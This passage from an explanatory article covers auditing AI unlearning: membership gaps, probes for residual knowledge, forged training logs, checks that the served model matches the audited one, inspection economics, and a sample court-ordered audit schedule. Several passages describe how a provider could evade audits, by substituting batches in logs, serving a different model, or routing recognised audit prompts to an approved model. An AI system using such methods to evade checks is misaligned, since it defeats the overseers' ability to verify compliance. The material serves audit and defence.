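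Gulati and Wunder measured the same gap under another name. After exact retraining, it separated deleted from retained records with an AUC above 0.99. But they estimated that if the company had deleted only one record for every hundred it kept, between 37% and 79% of the records flagged by their two best detectors would actually have been deleted. The gap is therefore better for confirming a known list of deletions than for discovering which records were deleted.

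Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods on questions about invented authors, using four criteria. The gap had to be clear, outsiders had to be unable to tell from the answers whose data had been removed, and the model had to forget the requested facts and keep the others. No method met all four. NPO met every criterion except keeping the other facts. DPO, which they trained to answer "I don't know", failed only because those answers revealed who had asked for deletion. Plain gradient ascent left too small a gap.

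The solution has two stages. The first trains the unlearned model further until the gap on the forget set reaches at least 6, which makes a typical fragment about 400 times less likely than before. In the second, the original model, rather than the unlearned one, drafts the answers that users see. If a draft's gap is above a threshold, the system rejects it, bars its content words and tries again, up to three times. If every draft fails, the system returns the one with the smallest gap.

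With an 8-billion-parameter model and the largest forget set, the average score for keeping other facts rose from 0.63 to 0.96, and the score for hiding deletions rose from 0.75 to 0.99. On news articles, where the two sets shared many names and phrases, the score for keeping other facts fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

However, the original model stays in service behind a rejection step and keeps everything it learned from the person's data. That knowledge is suppressed, and an engineer could restore the original model by removing the step. The rejections can also produce falsehoods. In one sample, the original model said that an invented geologist taught at the University of Karachi, and the final system said she had no ties to any educational institution. A similar answer about a real person could lead to a new complaint.

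The provider also computes the evidence. It picks whichever of four versions of the statistic best separates the two sets, and the first stage trains the model to do well on that statistic. A large gap therefore shows that the provider produced a model that treats the person's data differently. It doesn't show that the data is gone, or which model customers use. An auditor with both checkpoints should compute the gap independently. For an order against imitation, the auditor should use imitations of Bhosle instead of facts about her, with imitations of other singers as controls. Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone who obtained the weights of either model might use the gap to extract the deleted data, so the checkpoints should stay on the provider's machines.

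### Looking inside the model

A model may stop saying something while its internal activity still carries the information. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from that activity whether a text belonged to the forget set, the texts the model was meant to unlearn. They probed the model before and after unlearning and estimated how much of the information both versions shared. They call this shared information residual knowledge and measure it in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question perfectly.

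| Method (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | Forgetting score from outputs (higher is better) | Residual knowledge, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Exact retraining | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The near-zero result for exact retraining makes the other figures more credible because it suggests that the probes weren't just detecting a difference in subject matter. SimNPO and RMU look equally good when judged by their outputs, but SimNPO left almost twice as much residual knowledge. Residual knowledge also predicted how easily further fine-tuning could undo the unlearning, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 in three families of models, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a membership test.

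The probes can also pick out individual texts. If they give a text probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of belonging to the forget set, before and after unlearning, its risk score is

$$\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\,\big(1-|p_1-p_2|\big)$$

A text with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85 scores 0.82, so the model has probably retained it. A text whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.17 scores only 0.12. An auditor could use these scores to find which of a columnist's articles still leave a trace in the model.

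A high residual score is strong evidence against a company, but a low score is weaker evidence in its favour, because another probe might find more. Rankings of unlearning methods also don't carry over between tasks. RMU did best here, but in the experiment with photographs of Alex Ferguson and two politicians, a vague hint brought back most of the names. These probes detect whether a text was in the forget set, which is again a question about data. An auditor checking for Samantha Ruth Prabhu's face would need probes trained on pictures of her and of similar actors, but Goel and colleagues tested only English text.

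### Proving which data a company used

Even complete access to the weights doesn't let an auditor prove that a company left someone's data out of training. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Each training step calculates a change to the weights for every example in a small batch, then applies the average. Suppose a batch with the columnist's article gives the changes (2, 0) and (0, 4), which average (1, 2). Another batch, without her article, might give (1, 1) and (1, 3), which also average (1, 2). Both batches produce the same weights, so an auditor can't tell from the weights which one the company used.

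A training log doesn't prove which data the company used either. In a scheme called proof of learning, the company records its checkpoints, batches and settings, and an inspector repeats some steps to see whether each checkpoint leads to the next. The inspector has to allow small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. Using standard models and datasets, Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches whose results fell within that allowance. They conclude that the only auditable claim a company can make is that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny.

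Later work suggests that such substitution is harder than this implies. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, suitable substitute records are extremely rare. The volume of records that match a given change to within a small error $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of values in a record and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d-r$ is 20 and the error is 0.01, this factor is $0.01^{10}$, or 1 in 100 billion billion. The paper also argues that substitutes would look odd enough for statistical tests to detect. But a forger would search for a substitute deliberately, and the paper does not build a test that catches them.

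A company can make its records more credible by computing a fingerprint (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) of every batch and checkpoint during training, signing the fingerprints and giving them to a third party. It then can't rewrite the log undetected if someone complains later. If it retrains the model after a complaint, the auditor should receive the fingerprints of all the training files before the run begins.

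Secure hardware lets an outsider check the calculations without taking the weights away. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which the provider stores fingerprints of intermediate results from fine-tuning, and the client recomputes selected parts inside a protected area of a processor. Spot checks are good at catching widespread cheating but will probably miss a few false entries. If a company falsified 40 steps out of 100,000 and the auditor checked 300 at random, the auditor would have about an 11% chance of finding a false one. The auditor should therefore check the whole list of files and treat the recomputed steps as additional evidence.

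Cryptographic proofs could go further. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the private numbers in it. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites a system that takes under 15 minutes to prove the calculation behind a language model's answer, for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Training takes far more computation than answering a question, so proving a large training run this way looks impractical for now.

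None of these methods identifies who is in the files, so the auditor still has to search them with voice recognition and listen to the matches.

Dishonest providers can defeat some verification methods, as Xue and colleagues found in their survey, so an auditor should combine several.

### Whether customers get the audited model

The auditor's findings apply only to the model the company provides, and the company may run a different one. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), an earlier study found that a third of the Llama services it audited deviated from the published weights. The cause may be innocent, such as a compressed copy that costs less to run. But Tiwary and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on the "catastrophic failure" of unlearning when developers compress a model by storing its weights less precisely. A company could honestly pass an audit with the full model and then serve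 a compressed copy that can still imitate the person.

The simplest check is to send the same prompts to the public service and the audited copy, then test whether both sets of answers could come from the same model. *From Models to Services* reports that such a test, with about ten answers per prompt, had a median detection rate of 77% across a range of changes, so it can miss a substitution.

The audit prompts should look like ordinary traffic, because a provider that recognises them could send only those to the approved model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a method that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor generates several answers to the same prompt with the approved model, scores them all, and notes where the service's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land at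 any rank. If it ranks near the top for most of 500 prompts, the service differs from the approved model in some way. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead measures the probability that the approved model assigns to the service's answer, so the auditor doesn't need to generate comparison answers.

If the company cooperates, it can attach a fingerprint of the model's internal activity to each answer, and an auditor with the weights can verify that fingerprint. These checks cover the model, but the service also has filters and hidden instructions. The auditor's copy needs the same filters and instructions, or its answers may differ from the service's even if the weights are the same.

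### Fines and inspections

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model a company that decides how thoroughly to unlearn and an auditor who decides how often to inspect. The company chooses a number $\varepsilon$, where 0 means complete removal and larger values mean looser unlearning that does less harm to the model. In the simplest version, an ideal inspection misses the violation with probability $e^{-\varepsilon}$, so $m$ independent inspections catch it with probability

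$$1-e^{-m\varepsilon}$$

If the auditor earns the fine $p$ for each violation caught and pays $c$ per inspection, the most profitable number of inspections is $\ln(p\varepsilon/c)/\varepsilon$, or none if $p\varepsilon$ is no more than $c$. The table shows the result for $p = 20$ and $c = 1$.

| Looseness of the unlearning ($\varepsilon$) | Most profitable number of inspections | Chance of catching the company |
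|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |

The paper's most surprising result is that the auditor can inspect less when fines are high and deletion requests are numerous. As more people request deletion, unlearning does more damage to the model, so the company does it less thoroughly and violations become easier to catch. Each further increase in fines or inspections also helps less.

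In the model, the auditor always does better overall by announcing the number of inspections in advance. But if the auditor cares enough about income, the announcement also leads to fewer inspections and looser unlearning.

Lin and colleagues based their simulations on a classifier of handwritten digits with 7,850 weights, so their numbers are weak evidence about a chatbot. Much of the result also depends on the auditor having a financial stake in fines. In the table, an auditor paid this way would ignore a company that was slightly in breach, and a company still producing a few obscene pictures of Prabhu may fit that description. A court would do better to pay the auditor a fixed fee. It could announce the number of tests so that the company can plan for them, but keep the dates and prompts secret.

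### An example schedule

Suppose a court rules against a company whose chatbot can speak. Users build characters and can upload a clip to give them a voice. The company also fine-tuned its speech model on 300 recordings of an actor we will call Leela Sen, and offered her voice on a menu. Under the court's order, no character may use her name or photograph as its own, and at most 1 in 1,000 requests for her, including those with uploaded clips, may produce a recognisable imitation. The company must also redo the fine-tuning without her recordings. The chatbot may still discuss her career. The company must prove that it has complied, at 95% confidence.

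| What the auditor checks | Access | Test | Control | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and photographs | All characters and hidden instructions | Search for her name in every spelling and for her face | 50 characters that the auditor planted | The search finds all 50, and no others remain |
| Imitations that reach users | Customer accounts and logs | 10,000 different requests without clips and 10,000 with clips | The same requests for similar and invented actors | At most 4 imitations in each 10,000 |
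| Deliberate attempts | Filter settings | Four people with basic audio-editing skills try for 20 hours each | The same attempts with the filter off | No recognisable imitation |
| Fine-tuning data | Training files, signed log and checkpoints | Voice search of every file, and repetition of 300 training steps | Recordings of her that the auditor planted in a copy of the files | The search finds the planted recordings and no others, and every step matches |
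| The model in service | Audited copy, customer accounts and logs | Comparison of answers to 500 ordinary prompts | Two sets of answers from the audited copy | No more difference than between those two sets |
| Career information | Customer accounts | 200 factual questions about her | Similar questions about other actors | Accuracy within five percentage points of theirs |

The limit of four follows from the order's figure of 1 in 1,000. A service at exactly that rate would produce ten imitations in 10,000 requests on average, and four or fewer only about 3% of the time. The auditor should also mix known imitations into the outputs to measure how many the judges miss. If they miss 10%, the limit drops to three.

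The auditor doesn't need a membership score here, because the company is retraining, and the files and the log are more direct evidence. If the company asked to use unlearning instead, it would first have to retrain a model as a control, so it might as well deploy that model.

With the filter off, the speech model will probably still copy Sen's voice from a clip. This wouldn't breach the order, but the auditor should report it, because compliance then depends on the filter. The company should keep a signed record of the filter's settings and tell the auditor before changing them.

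After every change to the model, the filter or the hidden instructions, the auditor sends 3,000 new requests of each kind, and the service fails if any of them produces an imitation. A service that imitates Sen in only 1 of 10,000 requests would still fail a round of 3,000 about a quarter of the time, so the auditor should run the full test after a failure and before any fine. The auditor also runs the full test every six months and whenever the company introduces a new speech model. If the company stops offering voice cloning, the auditor can drop the requests with clips after confirming that users can no longer upload clips in the app, on the website or through the API.
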